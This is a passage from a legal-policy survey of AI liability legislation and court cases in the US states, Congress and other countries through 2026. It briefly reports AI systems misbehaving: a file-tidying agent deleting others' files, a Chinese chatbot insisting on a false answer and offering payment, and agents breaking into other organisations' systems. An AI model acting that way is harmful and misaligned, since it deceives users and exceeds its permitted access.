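Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the broadest liability shield, Illinois's SB 3444, in February 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would have protected developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with more than $100 million of computing power, from liability for "critical harms". The bill defined these as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted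 without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime for a human.

The developer would have qualified only if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and had published a transparency report. A developer with a similar protocol could have met the conditions by accepting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or by agreeing to let a federal agency evaluate its models. The act would have lapsed if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

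The shield would have applied only to catastrophic harm. If a careless developer's model seriously injured 99 people, all of them could have brought ordinary claims, but if it seriously injured 100 in one of the listed ways, none could have recovered for carelessness. The shield could be defended as protecting developers from claims that might bankrupt them, but it would have left victims of the largest disasters dependent on public money or their own insurance, and given developers less reason to prevent those disasters than smaller ones.

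OpenAI backed the bill, arguing that the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. According to a Wired report reprinted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), this was a change of strategy, because the company had mostly opposed bills that could make AI developers liable. Anthropic opposed the bill, and its head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, told Munis that a transparency law should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

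Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, criticised the fault standard. She said that companies that do highly dangerous things usually owe damages whatever their state of mind, and that it would be very hard to prove someone intended a harm involving AI. Her point is strongest for AI agents, because typically nobody chose the harmful act. Recklessness would have been easier to prove than intent, for example if a developer had ignored its own test results.

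The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) never came to a vote. The Senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times and sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026.

Anthropic supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would require developers to publish safety plans and make them liable if their models caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress.

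**Illinois's product liability bills.** Other Illinois legislators tried to make developers easier to sue. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a House bill would have made AI providers liable to injured users even if the providers had taken reasonable care and had no contract with those users. It would also have let successful claimants recover lawyers' fees, making smaller claims worth bringing. The House sent the bill back to its Rules Committee, which usually means a bill has stalled.

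Senator Mary Edly-Allen's SB 3590, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), was milder than its title suggests. It required a claimant to prove that the developer had failed to take reasonable care and, for a defective design, that a safer and practical alternative existed. It covered financial injury as well as property damage, so the company that lost €3 million in sales would have had an argument it lacks under most negligence law. The deployer in that case would probably not have been liable, because the bill made deployers liable only if they substantially changed the product or deliberately misused it.

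The bill was also poorly drafted. It made a developer liable "only if the plaintiff establishes" careless design, careless warnings and a broken express promise about the product. Because "and" joined the three, a claimant who proved only careless design would have lost on a literal reading. A court might have read the clause more generously, but defendants' lawyers would have argued for the literal reading. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3590* (2026) and *Bill Status for SB 3502* (2026) show that this bill and a similar one by Senator Rachel Ventura were both in committee in the spring of 2026.

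### What passed

Illinois did enact a law on the largest AI developers, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's opposition to state regulation of them. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes it as mirroring the California and New York laws. Illinois went further by requiring an independent audit every year from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, the Springfield Business Journal reported, while the industry group TechNet objected that auditors had no established national standards to apply.

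SB 315 leaves injured people's legal rights unchanged. The version the Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, capped penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, let only the Attorney General collect them, and created no private right of action. It also preserved all rights and remedies under other laws. OpenAI supported both SB 315 and another Illinois bill that had the opposite effect on victims' existing claims.

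California passed two laws that do affect private claims. Newsom signed both in October 2025, and they took effect in January 2026. Under Assembly member Maggy Krell's AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The law stops a deployer from arguing in court that it asked the agent only to tidy the file store, and that the agent alone was responsible for the deletions. That argument would otherwise have become more tempting as agents improved. Courts might well have rejected it anyway, but claimants no longer have to spend money fighting it.

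AB 316 does not itself make anyone liable, so the claimant must still prove the rest of her case. The act expressly lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If the file-deletion case arose in California, the software firm could not blame the agent's autonomy, but it could still show that the deletion would probably have happened even with the safeguard. It could also argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion. In practice, that may come close to the argument the act forbids, and courts will have to decide how to distinguish the two.

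State senator Steve Padilla's SB 243 gives individuals a right to sue operators of companion chatbots, which are AI systems designed to meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. They have extra duties to users they know are minors. Anyone injured by a violation can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees. The fixed minimum matters because emotional harm is hard to value. But the law is narrow, and does not cover an agent that manages files or payments for a business.

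| Bill | Liability clause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Attorney General could seek damages and penalties linked to computing cost | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Attorney General penalties up to $1 million | Law |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Attorney General penalties; no private right of action | Law, with penalties cut |
| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | Duty of reasonable care; Attorney General only | Delayed, then replaced in May 2026 |
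| Rhode Island S 358 (2025) | Strict liability of developers to non-users | Stalled in committee |
| California SB 813 (2025) | Safe harbour for certified developers | Stalled in the Senate |
| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | Shield for catastrophic harm unless intentional or reckless | Back in Assignments Committee, May 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3590 and SB 3502 (2026) | Product liability claims against developers | In committee, spring 2026 |
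| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Attorney General penalties; no private right of action | Law |
| California AB 316 (2025) | No defence that the AI acted autonomously | Law |
| California SB 243 (2025) | Private right of action over companion chatbots | Law |

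## Bills in the United States Congress from 2023 to mid-2026

Congress could settle these questions for all 50 states, because federal law displaces state law where Congress intends it to. Some members proposed making AI companies easier to sue, while others wanted to protect them from lawsuits or stop states from regulating them. None of the bills and drafts described below had become law by mid-2026.

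### Section 230 and the 2023 bill to limit it

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a false accusation on a website, the victim can sue the user but generally not the website. The protection does not cover information that the service helped create or develop.

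A chatbot composes its own sentences, which is a strong reason to think that Section 230 does not protect the company running it. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested this at a Supreme Court hearing in February 2023, but the Court decided the case without settling the question. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 as members of Congress, share Gorsuch's view. A company could reply that its model only rearranges other people's writing at a user's request.

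In June 2023, senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. It would have removed Section 230's protection against any civil claim based on conduct that involved an online service's use or provision of generative AI. State tort law would then have applied to the service as it does to other companies. The bill created no new claim, so a victim would still have had to prove negligence or a defect. It was broad enough that a social network offering an AI writing tool might have lost its protection for a post that a user wrote with the tool's help.

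Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent in December 2023. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, and the bill went no further before that Congress ended.

Section 230 matters more for chatbots than for agents. It would be of little use to the defendants in the file-deletion case, because the two victims are complaining about what an agent did to their files, not about anything it published.

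### Two opposite bills from 2025

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act on 12 June 2025. The bill, *S. 2081* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would make a developer immune from civil liability for an AI product's errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or a lawyer, uses the product to serve a client.

To qualify, the developer would have to publish a model card and the model specification before release and keep both up to date. The model card describes the training data, tests, intended uses and limitations. The specification covers the instructions that shape how the product behaves. The developer could redact trade secrets unrelated to safety if it justified each redaction. It would also have to tell professionals about known limitations and ways the product fails.

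The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. A developer would have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure. If it missed the deadline, it would lose its immunity only for later harm that the missing update caused.

If a radiologist used an AI tool that missed a tumour, the patient could still sue the radiologist for malpractice. She could not sue a developer that had met the conditions, even for training the tool carelessly. If the radiologist had also used the tool with reasonable care, the patient would recover nothing from either.

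Lummis's bill is based on the idea that professionals have a duty to understand their tools and need clear information to do so. This argument is good when the documentation would have warned the radiologist about the error. It is much weaker when the tool failed in a way nobody had documented, because she could do little about that risk and the developer could at least have tested for it.

The RISE Act would displace state claims wherever its immunity applied, except claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation and claims over non-professional use. Its wording could also block claims by people who are not the professional's clients. If the deployer in the file-deletion case were a law firm tidying a client's documents, the developer could argue that the immunity covered claims by outsiders whose files the agent deleted.

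Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Hawley took the opposite approach in September 2025 with the AI LEAD Act, after hearing from parents whose children were harmed by chatbots. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, the bill classifies AI systems as products and lets people bring product liability claims in federal court. Courts disagree on whether software is a product, so the bill would spare claimants an argument they might otherwise lose at the start of a case.

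The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would make a developer liable if the claimant proved any one of four grounds, and that it was a proximate (legally sufficient) cause of her harm:

1. **Careless design.** The developer failed to take reasonable care in designing the product. The claimant must normally show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable".
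2. **Inadequate warnings.** The developer failed to take reasonable care over instructions or warnings. The claimant must show that it knew of the risk or should have foreseen it. A developer need not warn about obvious risks, but the bill presumes that no risk is obvious to a user under 18.
3. **Broken promise.** The developer made a material, positive statement about the product, the product did not live up to it, and harm resulted. The claimant need not prove carelessness.
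4. **Dangerous defect.** The product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when used, or misused, in a reasonably foreseeable way. Here the developer is strictly liable, even if it had no contract with the claimant.

These are alternatives, unlike the three requirements that Illinois's SB 3590 joined with "and". Under the federal bill, a court may also infer a defect without evidence of a specific fault if the incident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and was not solely due to other causes. A product that breaks an applicable safety law counts as defective for the risks that law addresses, but compliance does not guarantee the developer a defence.

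The definition of "design" includes unexpected skills or behaviours that appear in the product, which is useful for claims about agents. The claimant in the missing-safeguard example would probably fail to prove that the omission caused her loss. Under the fourth ground, she could argue that the defect was the agent's tendency to delete other people's files, which clearly caused her loss. She would still have to persuade the court that this tendency made the agent "unreasonably dangerous", a phrase the bill does not define.

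The bill counts financial injury as harm, so the company's €3 million in lost sales would qualify if the case arose in the United States. But the company's right to sue is doubtful, because the section that grants that right lists only the federal and state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. The sponsors may have meant to include companies, since a section heading refers to harm to a "business or consumer" and the definition of a claimant includes corporations. The individual who lost €5,000 of files would have a clearer right to sue, and she could ask for her lawyers' fees.

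Under the bill, a deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the product or caused the harm by intentionally misusing it. A substantial modification is a deliberate change that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated and that alters the product's purpose, function or use. Telling a file-tidying agent to tidy files is neither modification nor misuse, so the deployer in our case would normally not be liable under the bill.

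The exception is when the developer is insolvent, beyond the court's reach or otherwise unable to answer for the harm. The deployer could then owe whatever the developer would have owed, and could try to recover it from the developer afterwards. This protects victims who can't collect from the developer, and gives businesses a reason to check a supplier's finances before buying its agent. If the developer is in court and can pay, the judge must dismiss the claims against a deployer who requests it and is not otherwise liable.

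If both contributed to the harm, the bill makes them "jointly and severally liable for the portion" that each one's conduct caused. This wording is confusing because joint and several liability usually lets a claimant collect the whole sum from either defendant.

**Contract terms.** A section headed "Unconscionable liability limitations" would ban certain terms from developers' contracts with deployers and from the terms and conditions of both. The ban covers terms that waive a right, rule out a court or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability under the bill or state law. It would probably cover many clauses that force customers into private arbitration or forbid class actions. A reasonable cap on damages could remain legal, and courts would have to decide what is reasonable.

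The AI LEAD Act would displace state law only where the two conflict, and states could adopt stronger protections. A victim could therefore still bring an ordinary negligence claim against a deployer that supervised its AI agent carelessly. The bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even over earlier harm. Developers could fairly object that they can't change what they have already done.

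| | RISE Act | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|
| Careless developer | Immune in professional use if it made the required disclosures | Liable if the carelessness caused harm |
| Strict liability | None | For dangerous defects |
| State tort law | Displaced where the immunity applies | Kept unless it conflicts; states may go further |
| Stage reached | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee, June 2025 | Referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee, September 2025 |

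Lummis's bill set its own start date at 1 December 2025, which passed without Congress enacting it.

### The moratorium and the executive order

The first serious attempt to block state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium in the 2025 budget bill, which the House of Representatives passed on 22 May 2025 by 215 votes to 214. The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems.

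The moratorium would have left most tort law in force. It exempted generally applicable laws that treated AI the same as comparable technology, which should have covered ordinary negligence. But it barred states from imposing requirements, including civil liability, on AI alone. Rhode Island's strict liability proposal would have been unenforceable, and the two California laws on private claims that Newsom signed that October probably would have been too.

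In the Senate, Cruz tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with him that had exceptions for child safety and for performers' voices and likenesses. She then abandoned the deal and moved to strike the moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it on 1 July 2025, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

The margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption, since Cruz himself voted to strike the clause after the deal collapsed. By November, Republican lawmakers were circulating similar language again (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Their attempt to attach it to the annual defence bill failed.

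President Donald Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the White House science office to recommend a federal law preempting state laws that conflict with his AI policy (Mitchell, 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). The order also created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Insurance Journal reported that Trump threatened to withhold broadband funding from states whose AI laws his administration judged to hold back American dominance.

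An executive order cannot repeal state tort law, and this one left victims' existing claims intact. The order could still discourage a state from passing a new AI liability statute, because the state would risk a lawsuit and the loss of federal money.

### Blackburn's draft

On 18 March 2026, Blackburn released a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages called the Trump America AI Act. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes liability rules that closely match those in the AI LEAD Act. Developers would face claims for negligence, strict liability and broken warranties, and deployers would count as developers if they substantially modified a product or intentionally misused it. The draft would also repeal Section 230 two years after enactment.

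Blackburn's draft would preempt fairly little tort law, although she presented it as a single federal rulebook. It would preserve any "generally applicable law, such as a body of common law" (law developed by judges case by case). Some of its provisions would override conflicting state laws, and others would let states go further. Victims would have new federal claims alongside most of their existing state ones. As of 20 March, Blackburn had not formally introduced the draft.

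### The Great American AI Act and its successor

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released another discussion draft on 4 June 2026. Their Great American AI Act would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that "development" covers what a developer does before deployment. In place of the state laws, the largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and undergo outside audits.

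The draft expressly preserves common law remedies and state laws on the use and deployment of AI. The common law remedies include product liability claims, according to *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The two victims in the file-deletion case would therefore keep any claim they have now.

The draft would restrict state legislatures more than state courts. It would preempt a statute that, like SB 1047, imposes a duty to take reasonable care before releasing a model. It might also preempt Illinois's SB 3590, which would create an AI-specific claim for careless design, because design happens before deployment. A judge could reach much the same result under the common law, and the draft would not preempt that decision.

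Tech firms welcomed the draft, while the consumer group Public Citizen objected that it left oversight to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to protect people from AI. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours.

Obernolte and Trahan turned the draft's rules for the most powerful models into a separate bill, which they introduced on 23 July. The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has a narrower preemption clause, which would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, where these relate to catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as the clause's targets. Under this version, a state could pass Illinois's SB 3590 or Rhode Island's strict liability bill.

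The FRONTIER Act drops the draft's express mention of common law remedies but preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers. The Supreme Court has sometimes read "requirements" in a preemption clause to include tort duties, notably in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a medical device case. A developer might therefore argue that a negligence verdict for failing to disclose a catastrophic risk imposes a new obligation. The argument looks weak because negligence law applies to everyone, but a sentence preserving common law claims would have ruled it out.

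The bill would, however, make licensed auditors, which it calls independent verification organisations, immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model they had assessed. The only exception is a federal claim for death or serious physical injury caused by the auditor's wilful misconduct. The victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual. An auditor that followed the bill's requirements and the government's guidance could not be found to have committed wilful misconduct.

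People who lost only property or money in such a disaster could not sue the auditor, however careless it had been. The immunity may persuade firms to take on work that could otherwise bankrupt them, but it would remove one reason to do it well, though careless firms could still lose their licences. Developers would get no immunity, so victims could still sue the company that built the model.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day it was introduced, and lists no later action. Trahan later proposed the CLAIM Act, and Hawley proposed a bill with the Democratic senator Chris Murphy, both after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems.

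## Liability proposals in other countries

Several countries outside the EU and the United States have passed general AI laws. Most of these laws set requirements for companies and leave compensation to older rules, but Vietnam's law specifies who must pay.

### Canada, South Korea and Japan

Canada's government proposed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. Companies would have had to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. The worst offences would have carried fines of up to C$25 million or 5 per cent of global revenue, whichever was greater. The bill was still in a House of Commons committee when the session of Parliament ended on 6 January 2025, and it lapsed.

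The AI act in Canada's Bill C-27 would not have given victims a right to sue. Its definition of harm included property damage and economic loss to individuals, but only for the purpose of setting out what companies had to guard against. The bill's privacy provisions would have let individuals sue for damages in some circumstances, so the government had evidently considered private claims and left them out of the AI part.

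A victim might still have used a breach of the act in a negligence case. Since *R v Saskatchewan Wheat Pool* (1983), Canadian courts have treated breach of a statute as possible evidence of negligence, not as a wrong in itself. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in June 2025 that the country had put too much weight on warnings and regulation.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with generative or high-impact AI. They must also manage the risks of high-impact systems and keep them under human supervision. Fines are capped at 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose them for at least the first year. The act contains no compensation rule. Victims must seek compensation under the Civil Act, which generally requires fault, or the Product Liability Act, which covers movable goods and may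 not cover software.

Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, is even milder than Korea's law. It asks businesses to cooperate with government policy and lets the government investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, but it sets no penalties. It also imposes few specific duties that a claimant could cite to show carelessness, whereas a Korean claimant could argue that a company was careless because it failed to supervise a high-impact system.

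### The United Kingdom and Italy

The United Kingdom has no general AI statute. In 2025 the Law Commission took on a review of product liability law, which rests mainly on the Consumer Protection Act 1987. That act defines a product as goods or electricity, so downloaded software may fall outside it. The Commission planned a consultation paper for the second half of 2026. Final recommendations will follow, and Parliament need not adopt them, so any new statute is probably years away.

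Britain already has a compensation rule for one kind of AI system. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must pay the injured person, who does not have to show that anyone was careless. The insurer can then claim the money back from anyone else who is liable, such as the manufacturer. The rule covers only vehicles that the government has recognised as able to drive themselves.

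Italy's parliament delegated AI liability rules to the government. Law 132 of 2025, in force since 10 October 2025, gave ministers twelve months to issue decrees on several AI matters, including civil liability. The liability rules must protect injured people, including through specific rules on the burden of proof that take account of the AI Act's risk categories. The law does not specify who must pay compensation or when, so it gives nobody a right to compensation until a decree sets those rules.

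This is close to what the EU's abandoned AI Liability Directive would have done. Italy had opposed the directive in the Council, but in 2025 its parliament authorised a national version, which could add to the differences between member states.

### Brazil

Brazil's bill 2338/2023, drafted for the Senate by a commission of jurists, originally had a more ambitious liability chapter than anything the European Commission proposed. *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso* (Mulholland, 2026) compares that draft with the text now before the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house.

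| Question | Jurists' draft | Text the Senate passed |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems | Supplier or operator strictly liable, in proportion to its part in the harm | General law; the court considers the system's autonomy and risk and the type of defendant |
| Other systems | Defendant's fault presumed, burden of proof reversed | The same as for high-risk systems |
| Harm to consumers | Consumer Defence Code | Consumer Defence Code |
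| When the burden of proof shifts | Always, for systems that are not high-risk | When the victim is in a weak position, or when the way the system works makes proof excessively onerous |

The Senate removed the strict liability rule from the bill before sending it to the Chamber. In April 2024 Senator Eduardo Gomes published a new text that combined ten bills. According to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, it still imposed a duty to compensate regardless of the system's degree of autonomy. In May the consumer organisation Idec (2024) asked for a stronger rule that would make the companies behind every AI system strictly and jointly liable.

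Gomes moved towards business instead. Data Privacy Brasil, a research and advocacy group, reports that he softened the bill on 28 November after requests from the National Confederation of Industry. The changes it describes concern workers' rights, so they are evidence that industry could get the text changed, but not that it asked for the new liability chapter. The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, according to the Senate's record, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (Senado Federal, 2023).

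Mulholland, a law professor in Rio de Janeiro, calls the new chapter a step backwards. She argues that strict liability for high-risk systems would have given companies a reason to assess risks and document decisions in advance. The Senate's text, she says, mostly restates existing law and leaves judges to work out the rest case by case. Other Brazilian scholars she cites think judges can usually do that well enough by interpreting the existing codes.

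A São Paulo case supports both views. A professional announcer sued a shopping centre's retailers' association, alleging that it had used his voice without permission in an advertisement made with a Microsoft AI tool. The trial judge dismissed the claim because AI had generated the voice. In October 2024 the appeal court set that judgment aside, held that using a commercial AI tool does not remove the user's duty of care, and ordered an expert comparison of the voices. The court rejected the defence without needing a special statute, but the announcer had to appeal to get the evidence examined.

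Mulholland accepts that the burden-of-proof rule is an advance but objects that it does not define when proof becomes too onerous. The rule is still broader than the presumption in the EU's directive because it applies to every element of the claim. Once its conditions are met, the judge must reverse the burden.

Reversing the burden helps most when there is little evidence either way. In the missing-safeguard example, the firm could still win by producing the test results. If nobody had run the tests, it would probably lose.

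Brazil's Chamber of Deputies set up a special committee on the AI bill in April 2025 (Câmara dos Deputados, *Ato da Presidência*, 2025). By December its rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not released his report, and a coalition of digital rights groups asked him to publish it with time for analysis (Transparência Brasil, *Open letter*, 2025). On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's speaker, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote again, saying that the text was unfinished and that he wanted an agreement with the Senate first (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). His caution makes sense because a bill that the Chamber amends must go back to the Senate. In July, Startupi reported that the vote would wait until after the October elections (*Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026).

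### China

In China, a court ruled on harm from a chatbot's false answer before the legislature had written any liability rule for AI. In June 2025, a user surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it insisted that it was right. It then said it would pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if the information proved wrong, and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court, which hears online disputes. He sued there, according to Sixth Tone, an English-language Chinese news site.

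Liang claimed 9,999 yuan from the developer. The court dismissed the claim in January 2026, and neither side appealed. The Chinese judiciary described the case as the country's first of its kind, according to MLex's *China court weighs liability in first generative AI 'hallucination' dispute* (2026).

The court first held that the chatbot could not make a binding promise, because an AI system has no capacity for civil rights and so "cannot make legally recognized expressions of intent" (translation by City News Service). It also held that the supposed promise did not bind the developer, because the developer had not authorised the chatbot to make it.

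Liang's remaining claim concerned the false information. The court treated the chatbot's answers as a service, not a product, as CADE Project's *Chinese court rules AI developer not automatically liable for hallucination errors* explains. Liang therefore could not rely on strict liability for defective products. He had to prove the developer's fault and a concrete loss, and he proved neither. According to Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations*, the court also warned that strict liability could hold back innovation in the industry.

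In Chinese courts, the standard of care depends on the kind of content. The law firm Gowling WLG describes the courts as strict on illegal content and transparency but "pragmatic on accuracy". This approach to accuracy is reasonable for a chatbot, since no developer can yet guarantee that every answer is true, and a user can check an answer elsewhere, for example on a university's website.

The two victims in the file-deletion case would have a stronger claim than Liang in one respect, because they could show a loss. They also could not check what the agent was doing. But if a Chinese court classified the agent as a service too, they would have to prove that somebody had been careless. The Hangzhou judgment does not bind other courts, and a judge could distinguish an agent that acts from a chatbot that only answers.

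According to DLA Piper (2026), a German appeal court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, held two doctors responsible after their company's chatbot falsely called them specialists in aesthetic medicine. The court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party. A consumer organisation had brought the case to stop misleading advertising, not to recover a loss. The two rulings are compatible because a company may have to stop its chatbot from making false claims without owing money to everyone who reads them.

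Another court in the same Chinese city, the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, did award damages. It ordered two AI service providers to pay a social media platform 100,000 yuan for using AI to mass-produce fake product recommendations, according to *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme* (Jiang, 2026). The claim was for unfair competition, which can help a business whose commercial adversaries misuse AI, but not a person whose files an agent deletes by mistake.

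### Vietnam

Vietnam has enacted the clearest AI-specific compensation rule among these countries. The National Assembly's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took effect on 1 March 2026. Under Article 29, if a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules for managing, operating and using it, the deployer must compensate the victim.

The deployer avoids liability only if the victim intentionally caused all the damage, or in cases of force majeure or emergency, unless another law provides otherwise. People who use AI for personal, non-commercial purposes do not count as deployers. A company that breaks the rules and causes damage owes compensation under ordinary civil law.

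Like Rhode Island's proposal, this rule would spare the victim in the missing-safeguard example from proving that anybody's omission led to the deletion.

A deployer that has paid can recover the money from the provider or the developer only "if there is an agreement between the parties". A large customer might negotiate such a clause, but a small shop that accepts a foreign developer's standard terms probably could not. An earlier draft treated high-risk AI as a "source of extreme danger", which could have made providers as well as operators liable without fault, according to VietNamNet. The final law moved the cost of unavoidable accidents onto the businesses that use AI, although they have much less control over a model's behavior than the companies that build it.

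Providers also have some influence over who pays, because they decide whether to classify their own systems as high-risk before putting them into service. The law defines high-risk systems as those that could cause significant damage to life, health, or the rights and interests of people and organisations, among other things. Deployers may rely on the provider's classification, but the authorities can order a correction, and the prime minister issues an official list of high-risk systems. Providers have a reason to choose a lower category, because high-risk systems must pass an assessment before use.

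A file-tidying agent would probably not count as high-risk, although a provider could hardly deny that an agent with access to a hospital's records might do significant damage. If the agent in our case were not high-risk, the two victims would still have to prove that somebody broke a rule or was careless.

Under a separate rule for hacked systems, the intruder must pay, and the deployer or the provider shares liability only if it was at fault in letting the intruder in. If the intruder cannot be found and the companies took proper care, the victim gets nothing. The European Parliament's 2020 draft would have made the operator pay in that case.

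The law encourages providers and deployers to buy liability insurance or make other arrangements to cover compensation, but does not require it. People entitled to compensation may therefore recover little from a small deployer.

### What the enacted rules have in common

Vietnam's rule and Britain's rule for self-driving vehicles both make one easily identified party pay without proof of carelessness. In Vietnam that party is the business that deployed the system, and in Britain it is the vehicle's insurer. The victim does not have to work out which company in the supply chain made the mistake. The party that pays then has to recover what it can from the company that built the system.

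The British version better protects both victims and those who pay them. Compulsory motor insurance means there will usually be money to pay the claim, and the insurer has a statutory right to recover from the manufacturer, so it doesn't need a contract that the manufacturer may refuse to sign. But each rule covers only a defined class of systems, and an office agent that deletes the wrong files would probably fall outside both.

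## Why the proposals stalled

Vietnam and Britain have each enacted a compensation rule for some AI systems, so such rules are possible. Some people involved in the failures elsewhere blame governments that refused to let the EU legislate on their private law, or a proposal that had to wait for another law. Others blame lobbying and fear of foreign rivals, a belief that existing law was enough, or sponsors who gave up liability clauses to get transparency duties. Each explanation fits some cases but not all.

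### National private law, and the belief that it is enough

The best-documented case is the EU's withdrawn AI Liability Directive, on which fourteen governments sent comments to the Council of the EU in October 2024. France recalled that at the meeting on 17 May, most governments had expressed "major reservations" about continuing the negotiations. The Commission announced the withdrawal almost nine months after that meeting.

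Some objections concerned whether the EU or its member states should decide. Lithuania complained that the disclosure rules interfered significantly with national procedure, and Finland strongly opposed any disclosure before a lawsuit. France did not want the EU's Court of Justice reviewing the remedies that French law offers against an order to produce evidence. The European Commission had expected resistance, writing in its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) that long legal traditions make governments reluctant to reform private law together unless there is a clear economic benefit or a new technology to adapt to.

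France also argued that its own law already did what the directive would do. French judges can order a party or a third party to produce evidence before a lawsuit begins, and they can presume a causal link. This argument is sound for France but weak for the rest of the EU. Belgium said its law has no such procedure for potential claimants, and Austria said its courts generally cannot collect evidence before a lawsuit. Denmark has no measure to help a victim find out whom to sue.

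Other governments objected to the substance, but for opposing reasons. The Netherlands thought the conditions for the presumption were so demanding that they would increase the burden of proof on Dutch claimants. Its example was an AI vacuum cleaner that bumps into a baby chair. The victim would have to show that the AI had failed to recognise the chair, even though broken steering could also have caused the collision. Austria also thought victims would gain very little. Italy, by contrast, feared "veiled forms of strict liability", and Denmark wanted to confine the directive to high-risk systems.

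Hungary, which chaired the Council's meetings in the second half of 2024, tried to save the proposal. The Council of the EU's *Presidency Discussion Paper on the AI Liability Directive Proposal* (2024) contains a much shorter presumption, without most of the conditions or the distinction between high-risk and other systems. The new draft met the main Dutch objections but went directly against what Denmark had asked for, and Denmark was one of its three most vocal opponents at the meeting on the draft.

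In political science, a veto player is anyone who must agree before a change can happen. When veto players want to move the law in opposite directions, it tends to stay the same, and the directive seems to have faced this kind of disagreement by the autumn of 2024.

This explanation fits California and Brazil less well. California can change its own tort law without approval from Congress, and Brazil's Senate was rewriting national law when it removed strict liability from its bill.

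### The directive that passed and the one that did not

The EU adopted the revised product liability directive, which the Commission had proposed on the same day as the AI Liability Directive. Industry lobbied on both. CCIA Europe's *9 Associations Call for Balanced Liability Rules for Consumers and Businesses* (2022) records a joint letter about them from a month before they were proposed.

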